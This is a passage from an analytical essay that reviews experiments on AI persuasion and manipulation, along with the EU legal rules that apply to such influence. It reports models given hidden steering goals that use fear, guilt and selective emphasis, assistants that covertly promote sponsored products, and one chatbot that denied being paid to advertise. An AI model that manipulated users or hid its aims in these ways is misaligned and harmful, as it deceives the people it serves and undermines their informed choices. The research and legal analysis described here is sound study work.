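The models' claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The researchers also used a second model to choose, from at least 12 candidate replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This selection made openly available models more persuasive, but they also made more claims and were slightly less accurate, although nobody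 had asked for either change. The carelessness test is meant to detect effects like these.

However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy may be a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, a rule against false statements might reduce a model's influence only a little.

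The experiment can't show how much of the shift came from leaving out the other side, because every persuasive model argued for one position and no group heard the best facts on both sides. Some people may have changed their minds because they learned something important, and others because they never heard the counterarguments.

### Faster than a debater

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether skilled people can persuade as well as AI. Its human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. The AI models, which again focused on giving information, shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

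The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them trained for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still lost to the AI by about four points. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters had taken a minute and a half to write 54. The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to a similar speed and length, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation then fell from about 37 to 12.

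Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a persuader had lied or invented things was almost unrelated to how many of that persuader's claims were false.

This makes the number of claims a possible problem for autonomy. Thirty-seven claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes are more than most people can check or even think about, so a listener may be counting arguments rather than weighing them. The researchers say that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. They also see some reason to doubt this explanation, because opinions formed without much thought usually fade sooner, yet the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months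 after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

In a separate experiment, people were asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, an AI that described what donations achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Facts about what a donation achieves are good reasons for giving. The AI was also selective if it didn't mention other charities that might do more with the money, but fundraisers are open advocates, and people don't expect them to recommend rival charities.

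### Products in the answer

A commercial assistant can emphasise facts selectively by naming one product and leaving out its competitors. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that did this. It guessed each user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant brand into its replies. The researchers told 179 participants that the participants would be assessing the chatbot's personality, and had them use it for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some used a version without advertising, some used one with unlabelled advertising, and some used one that put a "Sponsored" link below each reply containing an advertisement.

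Between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of those who received advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant who saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned assumed the chatbot chose them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of those with the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it. When the chatbot used GPT-4o, the more capable of the two models tested, people rated it as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertising than with none. When the researchers brought up advertising, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive.

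Each combination of model and version had only about 30 participants, and the chatbot advertised whenever it plausibly could, which a real company might not do. The experiment measured what people thought of the chatbot and its suggestions but didn't track what they later bought. Still, like the user who heard five facts out of ten, the participant who trusted the mention of Coursera mistakenly thought he was seeing what an impartial adviser would have picked.

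Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did observe people's choices. They had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one to keep, and secretly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. They picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average no better or worse than the others, much like account A in the original case. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent chose one, compared with 61 per cent of those who talked to an AI instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 56 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was instructed to hide what it was doing, 41 per cent chose a sponsored book, and only about 15 per cent of users reported noticing any bias.

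The models could use any persuasive technique, so these figures don't isolate selective emphasis, but they do suggest that the steering did people little harm by their own standards. Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept it, whether or not the AI had steered them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups exposed to a persuasive AI, so most of those who had wanted their book still did.

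This comes close to asking people whether they accept the influence once they know about it, but the answer is hard to interpret. A reader may keep a novel because it looks good and still resent how she came to choose it. Salvi and colleagues also told readers which books were sponsored but not what was good about the books the AI had passed over. Readers who had never heard of a book they would have loved therefore had no reason to regret missing it.

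It matters whether an advertisement appears inside a chatbot's answer or next to it. Two of the researchers behind the advertising chatbot reported in 2026, in an article republished in the trade magazine Inside Retail, that OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT but had said they would not alter the chatbot's replies. If a company keeps such a promise, users can recognise an advertisement next to an answer as advocacy and ignore it, whereas an advertisement inside the answer changes which facts the chatbot mentions.

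A user who suspects this can ask the assistant what it has left out, or ask it to make the best case for account B. This should work better against selective emphasis than against frightening or slanted wording, because the assistant can supply specific missing facts. But it depends on the assistant answering honestly. In Tang and colleagues' study, about 18 participants questioned the chatbot about its advertising, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise and had misled him with something "technically true". The woman with the savings might do better to ask the bank that offers account B, which has a strong incentive to tell her about A's charge.

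## Can damage to autonomy be measured when no one is hurt?

The woman with the savings ends the year with $10,400 whichever account she opens, so nobody could tell from her bank balance whether the assistant had damaged her autonomy. Researchers would have to look at what the assistant wrote, how her beliefs or choice changed, or what she thinks once she knows how it influenced her. The table matches what they can measure to the tests of manipulation.

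| What researchers can measure | The test it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative cues in a model's answers | Faulty-state, and reason-engagement if the cues crowd out reflection | Whether the cues affected anyone |
| Changed beliefs or choices | None alone, though they show that an influence worked | Whether good reasons produced the change |
| How far disclosure weakens the influence | Hidden-influence | Whether people are discounting good arguments because of their source |
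| What people endorse after disclosure | Informed-endorsement, and the second half of the standard reconstructed from Mill | Whether they are judging the choice or the method |
| Signs that users have handed over their judgement | Reason-engagement | Whether the model caused this or they chose to defer |

The interested-adviser and carelessness tests need different evidence, such as contracts and training records.

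### Ten thousand people and Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues measured cues and their effects in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States or India, and each considered a question about public policy, finance or health. The researchers treated cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in belief or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm.

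Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for example, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the "explicit steering" group, people talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more into the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit steering" group, the model had the same kind of hidden goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to manipulate people and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The third group read information cards instead of talking to a model.

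Everyone then gave their position again and had a chance to act on it. For instance, they could sign a petition, donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest a further bonus of about a dollar, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The funds, campaign groups and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

Neither option in these studies was clearly wrong. The risky fund might earn more or lose more, and the faster sleeping tablet left some users groggy the next morning. The studies are therefore closer to the savings case than to an experiment in which the model promotes something bad.

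To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on other people and institutions, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. Even the lower figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because the model still had a hidden goal. In separate simulated conversations, a model that only had to help someone decide produced cues in 1.9 per cent of its replies.

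The next table shows efficacy. The first three rows give the share of people who changed sides, counting only those who began on the side the model or cards argued against. The last three rows give the share of all participants who committed money.

| Outcome | After the cards | After non-explicit steering | After explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
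| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. The odds of changing sides there were 3.4 times as high after explicit steering as after the cards, and the odds that people already leaning the model's way would move much further were 4.8 times as high. The equivalent figures for policy were 2.1 and 1.5. In health, the model with no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Finance was the only area where talking to a model made people reliably more likely to commit money.

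Participants in India differed from the other participants on almost every measure. On policy and health, their beliefs strengthened less often, but they were more willing to act. We therefore can't assume that someone whose opinion has barely changed will behave as before.

### Why counting cues did not predict success

When the model was told to manipulate, the share of its policy replies that contained a manipulative cue more than tripled, but the number of people who changed their minds or acted didn't increase significantly. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue was significantly associated with signing petitions or donating.

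Perhaps obvious attempts to frighten people put them off. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed with companion apps after saying goodbye, either. The model may also have turned to fear when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would have led to the appeals to fear, not the reverse. Or the arguments may have accounted for most of the persuasion. Both versions of the model argued for one side at length, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving many facts persuades people better than other strategies. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

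The short list of cues is another reason for caution. It doesn't include slanted wording or selective emphasis, so the judge would probably find nothing in the wording answer or the one-sided answer about the savings accounts. The judge might even miss the fear answer, because the researchers define an appeal to fear as exaggerating a real danger or inventing one, whereas the assistant dwells on a real danger that has nothing to do with the choice. A low score would show that a model avoids eight particular tactics, but the model could still manipulate people in other ways.

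The control cards also complicate the results, because they were one-sided. In finance, participants read three cards praising one fund and three criticising the other. The comparison therefore shows how the effect of a conversation differs from that of slanted text, but not how either compares with balanced information. If selective emphasis damages autonomy, the cards may have damaged it in the control group too. In finance, more than a third of the control participants who initially preferred the criticised fund switched to the other. A fourth group that read the best points for both funds would have helped to show how much of this switching came from the slant.

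But even a comparison with balanced cards wouldn't show that anyone had lost autonomy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have worked well in finance because it let people engage more deeply with the technical details. If someone moves money into the risky fund because she now understands she can wait out a bad year, she has changed her mind for a reason. The researchers call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because they can't tell her apart from someone the model manipulated.

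### When only harmful choices count

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues included harm in what they measured. They gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about either purchases or personal conflicts. Each dilemma had four options, of which the researchers considered one the best and three harmful. The harmful purchases included products that didn't exist and products that were more than the person needed. The harmful responses to personal conflicts were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

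Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. The neutral assistant tried to help them, while the two manipulative ones had a hidden aim. One of the manipulative assistants also had a set of established psychological tactics to use.

With the manipulative assistants, people moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of the purchase cases, compared with 28 per cent for the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 36). In the personal conflicts, the figures were about 42 and 13 per cent. The psychological tactics made almost no difference to these rates, which fits the finding that more cues did not make Gemini more successful. Most participants described the manipulative assistants as helpful. In the purchase cases, 13 per cent of those who used the simpler one and 29 per cent of those who used the one with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive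 without being asked.

This is good evidence that an assistant can lead people into choices that are bad for them. But the measure can't detect manipulation that does no harm. If an assistant had frightened someone into choosing the best product, Sabour and colleagues would have counted this as a positive shift, just as they counted shifts that followed honest advice. In the savings case, neither account is harmful, so the count of harmful shifts would be zero however the assistant behaved.

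The measure also depends on the researchers' opinion of what is good for people. A man who has bottled up his anger for years might reasonably decide that he needs to vent. If an assistant helped him see this, his choice would count as a harmful shift even though he had thought it through and stood by it.

### Who decides what counts as manipulative?

Experiments with thousands of people are slow, so researchers have also tried to make software recognise manipulation in text. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of trials, based on 15 strategies compiled from earlier research, including flattery, false urgency, emotional blackmail and feigned concessions. The researchers tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a user asking for advice on a purchase or a career. In each scenario, the model had an objective hidden from the user. GPT-4o played the user,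 and another copy of it scored the conversations from 0 to 10 on every strategy.

Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it ranked above three of them on general ability, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative. Models almost never used crude tactics. Two of the 15 strategies, flatly denying facts and insisting on a falsehood after being challenged, didn't appear in any of the 13,000 conversations.

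The judge also read the reasoning each model wrote before replying. This could help with tests that refer to an influencer's aim, such as the hidden-influence test. If a model writes that it will avoid mentioning a charge because the user might object, that is some evidence of concealment. But a model's written reasoning may not show what shaped its reply, and the judge could miss a habit the model never wrote about.

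Yue and colleagues found that higher manipulation scores were associated with less resistance from the user, with a correlation of -0.89. GPT-4o played the user, so this is weak evidence about people. Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. Under explicit steering, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 64.5 per cent of Gemini's replies to simulated users, more than twice the rate in its conversations with real users.

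*CogManip* includes a check by people. Fourteen annotators trained in the researchers' guidelines scored 1,680 conversations, with two annotators for each. Agreement between such annotators would show that the guidelines are clear, but not that they describe manipulation correctly. Someone who doesn't think flattery is manipulative could still learn to score it as manipulative.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) use a framework called PUPPET to judge whether an influence is manipulative separately from whether it is wrong. They identify manipulation by how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits weaknesses and whether it targets the individual, though it need not have all three features. They then consider whether the influence benefits the user.

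In their experiment, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked an assistant for everyday advice. Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, some had a benevolent one and some had none. For instance, a lonely user might get an assistant instructed to make her dependent on it, or one instructed to support her independence. The experiment could detect harmless manipulation because the benevolent aims were also hidden.

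The researchers then tried four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, but none of the results corresponded to how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models did better when asked to predict the movement directly, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently overestimated it and others underestimated it. But even a perfect predictor of belief change could not distinguish manipulation from honest arguments that convince people.

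Human raters often disagree about what is manipulative. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used correctly classified about 95 per cent of a set of clear examples labelled by academic experts. On a harder set, which contained replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human raters only 57 per cent of the time. The researchers also had experts label a few of the harder cases and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with laypeople.

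Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Two of the researchers labelled the tactics in the same 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a comparable scale. A language model's agreement with them was no higher than 0.11.

Better training might make raters more consistent, but some of their disagreement is probably about what manipulation is. Raters who accept different tests for manipulation would disagree about the friends who shared articles on alcohol, however carefully they read the case. Asking raters separate questions, such as whether an answer hides its purpose and whether it arouses a misplaced emotion, would therefore be more informative than asking whether it is manipulative.

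### Does it help to know?

Smith and colleagues studied what happens when people find out about manipulation as it happens. In their study, 488 people asked an assistant for advice. The researchers had given the assistant a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the assistant's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the assistant could be manipulative. The screen then marked each manipulative reply with the kind of pressure it used, and these participants could click to see the exact tactic and the hidden aim.

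Without these disclosures, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the assistant was pushing. With them, beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. The labels came from the assistant's own plan, because the researchers had found no reliable way to detect tactics from the text. Users of commercial assistants would not normally have access to such a plan.

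The result suggests that much of the influence depended on people not knowing about it, as the hidden-influence test would lead us to expect. But the disclosures revealed the assistant's aim as well as its tactics. If you learn that an adviser is working against you, it makes sense to discount everything he says, including his good arguments. An experiment that revealed only the tactics to some people and only the aim to others could separate the effects of the two disclosures.

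Other disclosures, including the "Sponsored" labels on e-books and the warnings about slanted writing assistants, have done much less. Disclosure can even backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research on conflicts of interest in which people felt more pressure to follow advice after learning that they had reason to distrust it.

If a label makes no difference, people may not have seen it, as happened with the advertising chatbot, or they may have been unable to use it. Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't show readers what the message leaves out, so it wouldn't help the woman with the one-sided answer, which she already knows came from an AI.

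However, people may read and understand a label and still be influenced as much as before. As with the writing assistants, there are two possible explanations. They may still have good reason to believe what they read, as when a reader learns that a lobbyist wrote a sound report. Or the influence may persist even though they understand it, as when a man knows why an advertising jingle is stuck in his head but cannot get rid of it.

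Under the hidden-influence test, neither the report nor the jingle manipulates someone who is fully aware of how it works on him. This seems right about the report, but anyone who thinks the jingle is manipulative needs another test, such as whether it engages the listener's judgement. A null result can therefore show that an influence isn't hidden in the relevant sense, but not that it respects anyone's autonomy.

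Smith and colleagues also came close to measuring informed endorsement. At the end, everyone learned what the assistant had been trying to do and rated its advice again, including whether they planned to act on it. The ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell further among people who hadn't seen the earlier disclosures. But the assistant's aim was harmful, so people may have been objecting to where the advice led rather than to how it had influenced them.

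### Handing over judgement in real use

Experiments are usually short, and participants know they are being studied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude using software designed to protect users' privacy. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

They were interested in what they call situational disempowerment, in which people have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They looked for signs that a conversation could have one of these effects:

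- **Reality distortion:** the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a story about persecution.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves a moral judgement to the assistant, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves the assistant to make a personal decision or write a message that ought to reflect the user's own values.

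Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Such problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor for disempowerment, not as disempowerment itself.

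In one pattern, users asked the assistant for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. It supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending them, and the users appeared to copy the messages with few changes. This fits Mill's comparison of judgement to a muscle much better than the savings case does, because the user might be losing the ability to conduct a romance even if this one goes well.

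But these users asked for scripts, and we can't assume that the assistant manipulated them into doing so. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. A shy man who knows what he wants to say may express himself better with help. The software had access to users' requests but not to their values, so the researchers mainly report the potential for disempowerment, not how often it occurred.

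Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer who rewards a model for user approval may therefore be rewarding it for taking over people's decisions. These conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect a change in who was giving feedback. In a separate test, a model that developers had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

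Users give a thumbs-up straight away, when they may not know how an answer has influenced them or what will come of it, so it shouldn't be treated as informed endorsement. Some users later regretted sending messages that the assistant had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These judgments are more considered, but people who regret a message may have had a bad reply to it. If the same message had saved the relationship, they might never have asked whose words it contained. To find out whether people object to the influence itself, researchers need to ask them when nothing has gone wrong.

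### An experiment with two equal accounts

The savings case could be turned into such an experiment. Researchers would ask each participant to put an imaginary $10,000 into account A or account B, with the same terms as before, and promise to pay them a thousandth of the final balance. Everyone would receive $10.40 whichever account they chose, but they would have to work this out or learn it from the assistant.

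The researchers would assign people at random to the fear answer, the wording answer, the one-sided answer or a plain answer giving both final balances. In each of the first three groups, half the people would instead get a mirrored version that favoured B. The mirrored one-sided answer, for example, would say that B has no charge, a sound bank and a good app, and leave out its lower rate. Without the mirrored versions, a general liking for high interest rates could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant's answer.

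After choosing, participants would answer a few questions, such as what account A charges and which account leaves them with more money. Their answers would roughly measure how well the assistant had engaged their judgement. The full terms of both accounts would be one click away, and the researchers could record who read them.

Participants would then see the two final balances, the fee that the assistant's operator stood to earn, the plain answer next to the one they had received, and an explanation of how the one they had received was meant to work. They could keep their account or switch. Finally, they would say whether they wanted the assistant they had just used, the plain one, or either for a second paid decision. The researchers would tell them that the options in this decision were also equally good, so that nobody would pick the plain assistant just to earn more.

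Suppose that 50 in every 100 people choose A after the plain answer and 70 do so after the fear answer that favours A. If the groups are alike, the fear answer changed the choice of at least 20 people in 100. Suppose also that 65 of the 70 keep A after the disclosure. This doesn't show that they accept the influence, because the accounts are equal and they have no reason to switch. Their choice of assistant is better evidence of whether they accept it. If most of those 65 ask for the plain assistant, they are content with the account but object to how the assistant got them to choose it. That is what we would expect if the fear answer had damaged their autonomy without harming them. If most of them don't mind which assistant they get, the case against the fear answer is much weaker.

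The researchers could repeat the experiment with a charge of only $5, so that A is the better account. An informed person would then have a reason to keep A, so the chance to switch would reveal even less. But participants could still reject an assistant that had frightened them into a choice that left them slightly better off. If they objected as often as people in the original version, this would suggest that their objection didn't depend on the money.

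The experiment would have limits. A brief worry about an imaginary choice is milder than a mother's worry about her own savings. The researchers would also have to hide the study's purpose at first, though participants would have agreed to take part in research, unlike the people in the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

The hardest part would be writing the disclosure. People would be more likely to object to the fear answer if the disclosure called it a trick than if it called it a reminder of why savings matter. The researchers could have a critic of the answer write one version and a defender write another, and give each to half of the participants. If the two halves chose very different assistants, the experiment would have measured the effect of the disclosures more than people's view of the fear answer.

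## Should laws and AI developers' rules require harm?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some manipulation by AI, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. EU consumer law covers some of the same conduct without that condition. The savings case shows the effect of a harm requirement, because the assistant's operator would not violate the AI Act but could violate consumer law.

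### The AI Act's ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act binds both the company that supplies an AI system and the business that uses it. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To find a breach, an authority must establish every condition in the article. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets these conditions in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

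The system must use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Act doesn't define these terms. The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence people, or objectively aim to influence them, in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The fear answer seems to fit, and the wording answer may fit too, because it exploits people's dislike of losses. Deceptive techniques include presenting misleading information, as the one-sided answer does. The Commission lists "misdirection", or drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, as a subliminal technique.

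The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" to mean that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate people. The system may have learned to do so from its training data, or because human feedback rewarded it. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. So the operator couldn't defend the fear answer just by showing that nobody had told the assistant to frighten parents.

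Recital 29, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, also extends it to techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so the ban is wider than the hidden-influence test.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The European Commission takes this to mean a substantial impact rather than a minor influence. Authorities usually consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they may consider its effect on a particular person if the system tailored its approach to them.

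The distortion must result from appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options and the risks and benefits of each. The one-sided answer impairs this ability most clearly, because it leaves out the charge. The fear answer gives the woman almost nothing to compare the accounts with, but an authority might consider a minute's worry too slight to matter. The wording answer gives her every figure, so it is the least likely to meet this condition.

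The person must then take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken. All three answers meet this condition, because the woman would have opened account B without them.

Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and the woman's case doesn't meet this condition. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and judges significance by factors such as severity, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected. The woman has the same amount of money as she would have had with B, and in the variant she has $15 more.

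Although the European Commission says that the ban exists to protect autonomy, the loss of autonomy probably doesn't itself count as the significant harm. The Act already treats the impaired ability to decide as a separate condition. If the same impairment also counted as significant harm, the harm condition would add almost nothing.

Counting the operator's other customers doesn't clearly change the result. Someone with $2,000 to save loses $16 by choosing A, so a million such customers would lose $16 million. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as a relevant factor, but it also says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant", and a loss of $16 is probably neither.

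### Where lawful persuasion ends

The European Commission gives examples of manipulation that the ban doesn't cover. In one, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. They may find quitting stressful, but the health benefit outweighs the discomfort, so the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm. The Commission adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits. This is an odd claim, because subliminal techniques work by escaping people's notice.

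In another example, an app uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language, but tells them so and lets them choose whether to use it. The European Commission says this app doesn't manipulate anyone. The difference between the two cases doesn't change the outcome under Article 5(1)(a), but it matters under the standard reconstructed from Mill, because the learners have accepted the method and the smokers may know nothing about it.

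The European Commission describes a lawfully persuasive system as one that may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but is open about its objectives, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people evaluate what it tells them. Persuasion also tends to benefit both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. The savings assistant hides its operator's fee, so none of its three answers is persuasion in this sense.

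But a good deal of ordinary advertising also falls short of the Commission's ideal of persuasion. A perfume advertisement doesn't explain how it is supposed to work or help anyone compare perfumes. Recital 29 states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves. Few people would want to punish the wide range of influence that falls short of the ideal with a fine of 7 per cent of turnover, and the harm condition keeps most of it lawful under the AI Act.

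The European Commission also says that a practice is more likely to count as lawful persuasion if it complies with other laws on transparency, fairness and people's rights. So we have to look at those laws too to find out where lawful persuasion ends.

### Consumer law without significant harm

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers businesses that deal with consumers. The European Commission explains that an authority needs to show only that a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken. The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and the directive sets no threshold of significant harm.

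The one-sided answer probably breaches this directive because it leaves out a charge that an average consumer would want to know about, and the omission is likely to affect which account people open. An authority wouldn't need to work out whether customers ended the year with less money.

The wording answer is harder to classify. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. But the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and might be expected to subtract a $20 charge. The European Commission, however, cites a 2024 judgment in which the Court accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. The result could depend on evidence about how many people the wording sways.

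The fear answer might fall outside the directive's restrictions on aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion and undue influence, because a brief reminder of illness isn't obviously any of these. One factor in judging aggression is whether the trader exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. That fits the assistant that urged the woman to open A an hour after her diagnosis much better than the one that raised an ordinary worry. An authority might do better to treat the fear answer as misleading, because it presents A as safer for her children when B would protect them equally well.

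The directive's main limit is that it applies only to commerce. Writing assistants that shift people's opinions on the death penalty aren't selling them anything, and neither were the Zurich researchers when they posted on Reddit.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It isn't limited to purchases and doesn't mention harm. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the consumer directive or EU data protection law already covers. The savings assistant probably falls outside it on both grounds, since it answers one customer in private and helps to sell her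 an account.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would close part of this gap. It would replace the consumer directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and keep the directive's substance. It would also add rules on dark patterns, addictive design, influencers and personalised prices.

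Article 10(1) of the proposal forbids traders to run online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it covers every trader with an online interface. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters see manipulation as one way of distorting economic behaviour, so a court might still look for an effect on what people buy, but it would not have to find that the effect was bad for them.

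It is less clear whether Article 10 would cover the savings answers. A trader plainly designs its app's buttons and menus. But a court might treat a sentence that a language model writes for one customer either as part of how the trader operates its interface or as content that the interface displays.

The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances, including false claims that a product is running out, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal also targets shaming consumers who don't make the choice that benefits the business. That comes close to banning a type of emotional appeal regardless of its results. The fear answer hints at shame when it calls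 A the choice of a parent who plans ahead, though it doesn't criticize anyone for choosing B.

The proposal still includes a harm requirement in Article 13, which would forbid traders to use profiling to set personal prices for people they know to be minors or vulnerable only if they do so in ways "reasonably likely to cause harm". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal's article on personalised advertising doesn't contain such a ban.

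Another provision, Article 26, resembles the interested-adviser test. A trader that offers an AI agent able to make contracts for consumers would have to disclose any conflict of interest and any payment it receives for proposing a contract, and then get the consumer's confirmation. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) calls this the sharpest clause in the article. It would not help the woman with the savings, because her assistant only recommends an account and because Article 26 excludes financial services. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

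As of early December 2026, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, and its rules would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What an authority must show | Must the harm be significant? | The savings answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | A manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique that materially distorts a decision | Yes | Not banned |
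| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders dealing with consumers | A practice likely to change the average consumer's decision | No | The one-sided answer is probably unfair; the others are uncertain |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | An interface that deceives, manipulates or impairs free and informed decisions | No | Probably outside its scope |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or distort economic behaviour | No | Depends on whether an answer is part of the interface |

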